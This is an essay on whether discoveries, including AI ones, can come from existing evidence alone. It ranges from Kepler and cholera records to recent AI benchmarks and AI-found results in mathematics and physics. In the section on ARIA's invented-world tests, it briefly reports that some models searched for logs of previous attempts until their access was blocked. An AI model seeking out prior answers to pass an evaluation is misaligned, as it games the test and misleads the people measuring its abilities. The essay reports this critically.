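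Only a few things noticeably affect a planet's motion. The Sun has more than 99 percent of the solar system's mass, and the pull of a handful of planets explains almost everything else. Newton's law of gravity is also exact enough for tiny errors to matter. Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds per century are less than a ten-millionth of the angle it travels in that time, but they were enough to expose a fault in the theory. Old records also stay useful because the law stays the same. In 1846, Le Verrier could use a sighting of Uranus from 1690.

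Medicine has none of these advantages. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that patients who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed obvious that they would save lives, and doctors prescribed them widely. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did by randomly giving patients one of the drugs or a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed.

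| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths in an average of 10 months | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate. Both facts behind the treatment were true, but the drugs could also trigger fatal rhythms in a damaged heart, and nobody had a theory of the heart from which to calculate the net effect. A cleverer cardiologist might have worried about this, but I doubt that anyone could have arrived at the figure of 8.3 percent by reasoning alone.

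Existing records can also omit the cause of what they describe. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, cites William Farr, who showed that cholera deaths in London in 1849 fell steadily with height above the Thames. Low-lying districts were closer to contaminated river water, but Farr thought the cause was foul air collecting in low places. Djajadikerta argues that a machine trained on Farr's figures could have predicted which districts would suffer next, but could not have identified a waterborne microorganism as the cause, because nobody had recorded one.

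This is right about Farr's figures, but they were not the only evidence. In the same year, the London doctor John Snow argued that people caught cholera by swallowing something, since the illness starts in the gut rather than the lungs. The existing evidence was enough to propose that cholera spreads through water, but to justify the claim, Snow had to find out which company supplied water to the houses where people died in 1854. He found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses for a company that drew water from the dirty part of the Thames, and 37 for one that had moved its intake upstream.

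### Do people miss discoveries in existing records?

Discoveries from existing evidence might be rare only because few people look for them. Scientists get jobs and grants mostly for producing new results, and someone who reads widely in two distant fields may find no journal that will publish their conclusions.

The microwave background is again an example. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer Andrew McKellar worked out from the light of distant stars that certain molecules in space were about 2.3 degrees above absolute zero. Something had to be keeping them that warm, and in 1948 Alpher and Herman published a prediction of radiation that would do it. In 1950 the British astronomer Fred Hoyle used McKellar's temperature as an objection to the Big Bang theory, because he thought the theory required much hotter radiation. A standard textbook published the same year stated that the temperature had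 "only a very restricted meaning". Nobody recognised it as a sign of the predicted radiation until after Penzias and Wilson had found that radiation by accident.

It is hard to say how often people miss discoveries this way. Schindler's figures give some reason to think it is unusual, at least in physics. When the observation came first, the median time until someone had the correct idea was only one year. But his list contains only observations that someone eventually explained and that won a prize, so it can't include a clue that everyone has overlooked.

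Researchers have far more existing evidence to search than they used to. Kepler built his first model of Mars from twelve oppositions, while the PubMed database now lists more than 37 million biomedical publications. The growth is uneven because people collect most data on the questions they already think important. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers which found that research using AI covers a range of topics about 5 percent narrower than other research does, apparently because it concentrates on subjects that already have plenty of data. Hardly anyone has searched the published record systematically for missed connections, although the information scientist Don Swanson began doing so in the medical literature in the 1980s.

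## Can machines rediscover these laws from the same evidence?

Since the 1970s, researchers have given machines the evidence behind known discoveries to see whether they reach the same results. Such a test shows less when the material already contains much of the discovery. For example, a simple program can find Kepler's third law in three steps if someone gives it the right two columns of numbers.

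### Finding a formula in a table

Patrick Langley wrote the first version of the program BACON in the 1970s, and later developed it with Herbert Simon and others. It looks for laws in tables of numbers using a few rules:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row, report it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, multiply them.

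The table applies these rules to the planets, using modern values. *D* is a planet's average distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's, and *P* is its period in years.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.39 | 0.24 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
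| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program divides *D* by *P*. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies them and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies these two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states.

In an experiment published in 1990, Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 students the same two columns without saying what the numbers were. Four found the law, and a fifth came close. They searched much as BACON did, trying one formula after another and using the errors to choose the next.

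Kepler had both columns by 1596 and took another 22 years to find the formula. The students had some large advantages over him. They knew that a formula existed and that these two columns were enough to find it. Kepler had also considered geometrical solids, and he had no guarantee that any simple rule existed. The column of distances itself came from a theory, since astronomers could observe only directions.

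The students' numbers were also good. According to AI Engineer's *autoresearch and automated experimentation*, the 1977 version of BACON could not handle noisy data. With Copernicus's distances, the last column would have differed by nearly 20 percent between Mercury and Venus, so a program searching for a constant would have missed the correct law.

### Finding a missing assumption

Kepler's third law describes the planets' motion without explaining it. *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) presents a program to help explain such laws. Given a law and a set of assumptions from which it does not follow, the program looks for the missing assumption that would allow the law to be derived.

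Srivastava and colleagues' main example concerns two bodies moving in circles around a common centre. It uses five assumptions: Newton's law of gravity, the formula for the force that keeps a body on a circle, the statement that these two forces are equal, the relation between period and frequency, and the position of the centre. Together they imply Kepler's third law. The researchers removed the law of gravity and asked the program to find it.

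A simpler version, in which the Sun stays still, shows why this is possible. A planet of mass *m* moving in a circle of radius *r* with period *T* needs a force towards the centre of:

*F* = 4π²*mr*/*T*²

Kepler's third law says that *T*² = *kr*³, where *k* is the same for every planet. Substituting this gives:

*F* = 4π²*m*/(*kr*²)

The force must therefore weaken with the square of the distance. To reach the full version, the program uses a general method that combines all its equations, splits their set of solutions into separate pieces, and takes the equations that define each piece as candidates. It then tests whether the law follows from the known assumptions plus a candidate.

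The program recovered each of the five assumptions when only that one was missing. With two or three missing, it succeeded in five of ten cases. It succeeded in all four cases where it still had the law of gravity, but in only one of the six without it.

Even the program's successes start with much more than Kepler knew. Srivastava and colleagues gave it a version of Kepler's third law that contains the masses of both bodies and the gravitational constant, which came from Newton's theory. The remaining assumptions already include a symbol for the force of gravity. The program can therefore replace a piece removed from Newton's theory, which is much easier than building the theory from Kepler's results.

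### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

BACON and AI Noether work with quantities people have chosen. A neural network can instead learn from raw positions and form its own internal quantities. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned the law of gravity.

Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next position very accurately, even for solar systems outside its training data.

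Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points and had it predict the rest. A network that relied on Newton's law should have needed few examples, but this one's predictions were badly wrong. They also ran an equation-finding program on its predictions for other solar systems. Each sample of systems produced a different meaningless formula. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the two masses. The same procedure did recover Newton's law from a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

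Part of this test required information that the orbits barely contain. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so its positions do not show how strongly the Sun pulls on it. That could explain some of the strange formulas, but not the failure on our own solar system, where Vafa and colleagues had scaled the forces so that a planet's mass did not matter. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion around each other does reveal their masses, and got another wrong formula.

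In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and the network had to learn from examples which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it had trouble working out distances. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added small random errors during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes.

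They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, but the force less well. With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly, but the dimensions of the ellipse less well. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

This is a good answer to the claim that such networks cannot represent forces, but calling the network "Newtonian" gives it too much credit. A planet's next position is roughly where it would be if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed, plus a shift proportional to the force. A network that predicts well from two positions must therefore compute something close to the force. Liu and colleagues also knew to look for a force, and they gave the network two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs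 no more. They acknowledge that their network does not produce an explicit law. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so training for accurate prediction would not have favoured the Newtonian one.

### Two tests for discovering relativity

A language model could start from the whole written record, as a scientist does, instead of one table or set of orbits. But current models have been trained on many explanations of relativity, so asking them to derive it mostly tests recall. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training a model only on material from 1911 or earlier and testing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

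The cutoff year makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so the training text could include his main physical idea, leaving the model to find the geometry and equations. The test would be much harder for a model trained only on text from before 1907.

Benrimoh and colleagues gave a more detailed procedure for their Einstein Test in May 2026:

1. A committee chooses a past breakthrough without telling the machine's developers which one.
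2. It assembles the knowledge available before the breakthrough and removes everything later.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time.
4. The machine may ask for experimental data. The testers supply the data if an experiment of that period had produced them or could have done so.
5. If the methods of the period could not supply the data, the machine may design its own experiment, and the testers must have someone carry it out.
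6. The machine passes if its theory is equivalent to the historical one, or better.

Because of the fourth and fifth steps, the test partly measures how well a machine chooses experiments. A machine that passed without asking for new data would show that the existing evidence was enough to propose the theory. If it passed only after a new experiment, it would show scientific ability, but not whether the existing evidence was enough. Anyone running the test should therefore publish the machine's requests for data along with its answer.

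The description of the problem can also give away the solution. Benrimoh and colleagues warn about this, but one of their own examples does it. For special relativity, they suggest asking the machine to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed time dilation in 1905. It was a consequence of the theory, so the machine would learn from the question that time can run at different rates.

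### Language models trained on old text

Date-limited language models already exist, though they are far smaller than the best current models. In a project called Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from texts with a cutoff date of 1900. Hla then gave the model the observations that led to modern physics and the assumptions that physicists had come to doubt, and asked it for an explanation.

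A few answers came close. In some, light came in definite amounts of energy, and in others, gravity and acceleration were equivalent within a small region. A modern language model judged the answers. Hla doubted that such a small model was really reasoning.

Those doubts seem justified, because finding the suspect assumption was a large part of what set Einstein apart from Lorentz. A modern model used as a judge also knows the right answer and may read it into a vague sentence. And a model that produces many fluent answers will produce a few that resemble the truth by chance. To rule out both problems, the testers would need to count the wrong answers too, and have judges pick the correct answers out of a mixture without knowing which theory was later accepted.

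Later text can also leak into the training data. For example, a library may date a reprint by its original edition and miss a modern preface. A few sentences about relativity could spoil the test. According to the description of one of Hla's stricter models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard model trained on 22 billion tokens "includes some post-1900 data". Hla trained the stricter model on text with a firmer cutoff and filtered its physics books for anachronisms.

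Hla also made *GPT-1905*, a version with a later cutoff. It has the same number of parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers. Its cutoff falls just before special relativity, so the training text can include Lorentz's theory of electrons and Max Planck's early work on radiation. That text is closer to what Einstein had, at least in date.

Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026, is much larger. *Introducing talkie* reports that it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late for a test on relativity, but just before Dirac's paper on the anti-electron. A fair test would give the model Dirac's equation and the objections to his idea that the holes were protons, all published by 1930, and ask what the holes are.

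Talkie's makers have so far run a simpler test, described in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*. They measured how surprising short accounts of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that the cutoff mostly works, but it gives little evidence about whether the model could discover anything.

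If one of these models fails to find relativity, there are several possible reasons besides a lack of evidence:

- **Size.** The best current models learn from trillions of tokens. A common rule of thumb is that a model makes good use of its training budget with about 20 tokens per parameter. Talkie has 20, but Hla's first model had only about 7.
- **Content.** Newspapers and general books contain little physics, and scanning software often garbles equations.
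- **Language.** Lorentz's 1895 book and Wien's review of ether experiments were both in German, so a model trained on English text would miss them.

Developers cannot fix this simply by collecting more data, because the amount of text written before 1905 is limited. Talkie's makers planned a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which would still be far behind current ones. A useful check would be to give a model trained only on old text problems that physicists had solved before its cutoff, such as deriving Fresnel's formula from Lorentz's equations, with the solutions left out of its training text. If it failed those too, we could learn almost nothing about the evidence of 1905 from its failure to find relativity.

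### Could a language model make Einstein's jump?

Some researchers think more text and larger models would not help. Zahavy bases his argument on a diagram that Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A line at the bottom represents experience, and above it are the axioms, or basic assumptions, of a theory. Straight lines lead down from the axioms to their consequences, which scientists can compare with experience. A curved arrow leads up from experience to the axioms. Einstein thought scientists had to make this jump by intuition because no logical path led there.

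Zahavy allows that a model, besides working out the consequences of given assumptions, might notice that Newton's instantaneous gravity conflicts with the rest of physics. But noticing the conflict does not supply the equivalence principle. A system that tried only to describe its data as briefly as possible might add Vulcan to Newton's theory instead, because curved space makes a theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. According to Zahavy, Einstein got past this by imagining what it feels like to fall or to stand in an accelerating lift. A language model has only descriptions of falling to work from, since it has no bodily experience.

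Very little data pointed to general relativity, as Zahavy says, but that does not show that a language model cannot make the jump. The facts behind the equivalence principle were ordinary and are easy to put into words. Zahavy reports no experiment in which a model has the relevant facts and fails. Zahavy cites Vafa and colleagues as evidence that AI systems learn shortcuts instead of laws, but they trained a small network on coordinates, not a language model on physics.

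Zahavy also accepts that the ARC puzzles already require abduction, but objects that they leave out the physical imagination Einstein used. In these puzzles, the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few coloured grids. If Zahavy is right, a model that can solve them is capable of abduction, and the limit applies only to abduction that uses physical imagination. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, call the limit "debated" because laboratories have confirmed some hypotheses that AI systems proposed.

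Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* They divide discoveries in physics into three rough categories: new solutions and capabilities, such as predicting the weather; new equations and laws, such as Kepler's; and new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as general relativity. They find AI successes in the first two categories but none in the third.

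Shalyt and colleagues think AI lacks judgement about which strange ideas are worth years of work. They do not think the cause is a lack of creativity, and cite recent AI results in mathematics as evidence. Physicists rarely write down how they choose which ideas to pursue, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards what most experts would say, whereas Einstein held on to an unpopular problem for years. Shalyt and colleagues suggest training AI to propose questions and to keep working on ideas that most of a field rejects.

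It is fair to leave their third category empty for physics in mid-2026, but this is weak evidence of a lasting limit, because people have made very few discoveries of that kind and AI systems capable of serious research are recent. The argument from history also doesn't depend on the third category, since Kepler's laws belong in the second and Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune would presumably go in the first. A machine that could make only discoveries like these would still find out new things about the world.

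Shalyt and colleagues also consider that the remaining theories in physics may be too complicated, or too hard to test, for anyone to find. To test this, they suggest giving AI invented worlds with simple hidden laws. If it can find those laws but no new ones in our world, the limit may lie in physics rather than in the AI.

### Given data or chosen experiments?

Invented worlds solve the memory problem, because no book describes them. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built five of them, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. An AI system called Albert has up to 24 hours to find the rules, using three to six simulated instruments. One part of the system proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test and a third runs the experiment.

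ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports rapid improvement over six months. Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only two with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini did better on cause and effect, finding every rule, while GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three rules in ecology, genetics or physics. These scores somewhat overstate the models' performance, because ARIA counted the best of three attempts and did not deduct points for wrong rules. In early trials, some models searched for the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA blocked their access.

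Albert always chooses its own experiments, so ARIA's results cannot show how it would do with someone else's data. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without this choice, in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. In one version, a model places particles in a world, watches them move and tries to work out the law. In the other, the computer places the particles at random. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in the results must come from the choice of experiments.

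For models with freely available weights, it made little difference who chose the experiments, apparently because these models both chose poorly and drew poor conclusions from the results. Wiemann and colleagues conclude that understanding a world depends on revising hypotheses through well-chosen experiments. Even the strongest model they tested passed only about half the worlds, and the models consistently failed on worlds with something hidden, such as an unseen type of particle. Le Verrier faced a similar problem with Uranus, though he already knew the law of gravity and had to find only the hidden body.

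*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models find scientific laws from data they are given and from data they choose, using both real laws and altered versions of them. The test included recent laws from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' training data ended. In one condition, a model was given four observations. In another, it ran its own experiments until it was confident enough to stop. The table shows how often three of the models found the exact formula for the recent laws.

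| Model | Version of the law | Four given observations | Own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Altered | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Altered | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Original | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Altered | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Original | 13.9% | 6.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that choosing experiments helps strong models and harms weaker ones, but the evidence for harm is stronger. Each figure comes from about 72 attempts, so Astra improved from 7 successes to 12, which could easily be chance, while Terra fell from 15 to 5 on the original laws. The amount of data also differed between the two conditions because the models decided when to stop, and an overconfident model could have stopped after too few experiments.

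Memory had a larger effect than the choice of experiments. With four given observations, the models found the exact formula for famous laws 58.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 21.3 percent for recent laws. When Zhao and colleagues altered the famous laws, no model found any exact formula from the given data. They think familiarity with the original laws kept the models from accepting the altered ones. That is plausible, but four observations may also be too few to determine an unfamiliar formula. A model that already knows Newton's law can recognise it from very little data, an advantage Newton did not have.

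## Has AI made new discoveries without new experiments?

AI has made new discoveries in mathematics without new experiments. During 2026, AI systems settled several questions that people had worked on for decades. This required no measurements because a proof settles a mathematical question, and anyone can check a proof without observing the world. There are far fewer documented examples of such discoveries about nature.

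### Points at distance one

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Two grid points *a* steps apart horizontally and *b* steps apart vertically are at distance √(*a*² + *b*²). Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts all 16 at distance 1.

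This works because 65 is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of that kind doubles the count, but it also makes the distance longer, and the grid has to be big enough to contain it. The number of pairs therefore grows only a little faster than *n*:

pairs ≈ *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

*C* is a constant, so the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

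On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI's researchers asked the model whether Erdős's conjecture was right.

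Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, checked the proof and simplified it. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. Treat each grid point as a number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this number system the prime 5 splits into two factors, (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Choosing between such factors is what produces many points at the same distance.
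2. Replace this system with larger ones, in which each number corresponds to *f* points in the plane instead of one. A single ordinary prime can now split into *f* pairs of factors, so the number of choices grows exponentially with *f*.
3. Take all the numbers whose *f* points lie within a fixed distance of some centre, and plot just one of the *f* points for each. This gives at most *B*^*f* points and about *A*^*f* pairs at distance 1, where *A* and *B* are constants.
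4. In suitable systems *A* is larger than *B*. The number of pairs is then about the number of points raised to the power log *A* / log *B*, which stays above 1 however large *f* becomes.

Erdős kept one number system and used more and more primes, whereas the new construction can keep one prime and use larger and larger number systems. These systems must grow without becoming too complicated in another respect, and number theorists had known since the 1960s that such systems exist.

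Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, explains in the same paper why people had missed this. To find it, someone had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone believed, think that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the right part of number theory. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine authors, had thought about the problem a little and says it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

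This connects published results from two fields, which is the kind of new connection Patel found missing in 2023. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, Bloom complained that a later OpenAI proof took ideas from earlier papers without citing them. He doubted that the model had thought of them itself, since such models usually start by searching for everything written on a problem. His complaint about credit is fair, but it doesn't count against the proof as a discovery from existing evidence, because such discoveries are made by reading what others have found and going a step further.

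### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. If the determinant is never zero, different inputs that are close together give different outputs. The conjecture says that different inputs then give different outputs however far apart they are, and that another rule of the same kind reverses the first.

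On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on the social network X. He had found it with the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, which takes its title from the post. The rule turns *x*, *y* and *z* into these three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
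- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. By the next day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had confirmed all of this in the proof-checking program Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

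Finding the rule was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of such a rule would normally contain about 1,300 terms that vary from place to place. All of them have to cancel, but three formulas of this size have only 360 adjustable coefficients. Tao concludes that a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed.

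Mathematicians later worked out why the rule exists. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split back into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, which is why three inputs give the same output. A small change to the cubic moves each factor only slightly, so near any one of these splittings it is still clear which factor was the separate one. Restricting this multiplication to a suitable three-dimensional slice gives Alpöge's rule. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

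### An algorithm nobody can use

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition states a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its stated value. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods took 2^(*cn*) steps, with *c* well below 1. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that *c* can't be made as small as we like.

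In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each produced an algorithm that refutes it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time, which apart from a constant in the exponent is:

2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

The number multiplying *n* is now log log *n* / √log *n*, which falls towards zero extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out, it is about 0.97 for a million variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type beats the best older methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could ever run the algorithm on a problem that needs 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, and reasoning established an advantage that no experiment could have shown.

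Hundreds of results in computer science had assumed the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that many still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older conjecture, from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. The hypothesis also turned out to have a short refutation. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites a November paper by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass with "an elementary refutation" in its title, which suggests that people could have refuted the hypothesis years earlier.

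Much of the support for these conjectures was that able people had looked for counterexamples and failed to find any. Richard Dawid's argument for string theory has the same form, and arguments of this kind are weak if the search was poor. Bloom thinks most of the effort on Erdős's problem went into proving the conjecture, which would mean the search for a counterexample was poor.

### Why a proof does not settle a claim about nature

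A mathematician chooses assumptions and can prove what follows from them without knowing whether they describe the world. Dirac's mathematics, for example, allowed both the positron and the magnetic monopole, but experimenters have found only the positron.

A more recent example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to calculate how fluids move. Quanta Magazine reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, found by 10,000 AI agents and checked in the programming language Lean, that the equations can "blow up". In such cases, according to Scientific American, they give a fluid an infinite speed at some points, which is impossible in nature. The proof therefore shows where the equations stop describing a fluid, but not what the fluid does instead. Physicists already knew that these equations must fail at small enough scales, because the equations treat a fluid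 as continuous when it is made of molecules.

Even in mathematics, people can have a checked proof and still lack an explanation. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that people may need years to understand the proof, although a computer can check it within hours.

### A formula for gluons

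Theoretical physics lies between mathematics and experiment. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (February 2026) described a formula for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision's outcome from a number called an amplitude. Each gluon's spin relative to its motion is labelled either plus or minus. Physicists had long assumed that if exactly one gluon is minus, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) explains that the amplitude is not zero in a special arrangement called the half-collinear limit.

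The physicists on the project had calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got very long expressions. GPT-5.2 simplified these, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. This search for a pattern in existing results resembles Kepler's search for his third law. Another OpenAI model then proved the formula in about 12 hours, and the physicists checked it against a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 also helped extend the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

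These checks show that the formula follows from the accepted theory of gluons. Nobody compared it with data from a collision, and a direct comparison is impossible because the half-collinear arrangement requires either complex-valued momenta or a space-time with two dimensions of time. So the physicists learned something new about the theory, but about gluons only to the extent that the theory is right. Shalyt and colleagues put AI's formulas for amplitudes in the same category as Kepler's laws, which is generous because observations of the planets could have contradicted Kepler's laws.

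### Old ciphers

Records alone can settle some facts about the world. The news agency AFP reported in October 2026 that people using general-purpose AI models had solved dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. Carter Church, an engineer, decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that most of the ciphers on it had been solved since mid-September.

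A correct solution to a cipher largely proves itself, and the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out why in the 1940s. Suppose a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸, so picking out the right one takes 88 bits of information. English is so repetitive that each letter of a message supplies about 3.2 bits towards this, because most strings of letters are not English. The number of letters needed is therefore:

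88 / 3.2 ≈ 28

If a message is much longer than that, a wrong key almost never produces readable text. A key that turns hundreds of symbols into a sensible letter is therefore almost certainly right, and we need no further observation to believe it.

Many historical ciphers used hundreds of numbers for syllables and names, so they need longer messages. The test also fails if the solver can adjust the key along the way. Most of the many solutions announced for the Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in an unknown script, are overfitted because they allow so many exceptions that almost any text would fit.

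For the ciphers that passed the test, AI helped establish new facts about the past from existing evidence alone. These are facts about what someone wrote, though, and the writer had put the whole answer into the message, whereas existing evidence about nature is usually incomplete.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

Don Swanson of the University of Chicago showed in 1986 how a medical idea can lie unnoticed in published papers. In Raynaud's disease, the small blood vessels of the fingers close in the cold. Some papers reported that patients often have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups of papers did not cite each other. Swanson combined their findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

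Swanson did this by reading, aided by database searches, and only later developed software for it. Patel expected language models to do this kind of reasoning.

In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah published a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks. Some had Raynaud's on its own, and others had it because of another disease. Among those with Raynaud's alone, 5 of the 11 taking fish oil no longer had an attack when the researchers chilled their hands, compared with 1 of the 9 taking olive oil. The patients with another disease did not benefit, which Swanson could hardly have predicted from the papers.

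The published papers were enough to propose the treatment, but not to justify using it. Even the trial provided only modest evidence. If fish oil did nothing and six of those 20 patients were going to improve anyway, at least five of the six would end up in the fish-oil group by chance about one time in eight.

In 1988, Swanson proposed that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine. Two randomised trials of magnesium appeared in 1996. In one, the frequency of attacks fell by 42 percent with magnesium and 16 percent with a placebo. The other found no benefit.

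### The co-scientist and the bacteria

Google's Co-Scientist does something similar with language models. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, describes it as one of several systems in which AI agents propose ideas and criticise one another's. Its best-known result concerns how certain pieces of DNA get into many species of bacteria, a question that José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had studied for years. These pieces spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles, but a virus can usually infect only a few species.

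The laboratory had found the answer but not published it. These pieces of DNA make their own shells and attach tails taken from different viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so using different tails lets the DNA enter different species. The researchers gave Co-Scientist the question and some background. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched their finding. Penadés and colleagues reported this in 2025.

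New Scientist then pointed out that the background included a 2023 paper by the same team that already said these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine. The small remaining step was to suggest that the tails could come from viruses of many species. According to New Scientist, the team had not taken it straight away because they had at first assumed the tails had to come from a virus in the same cell.

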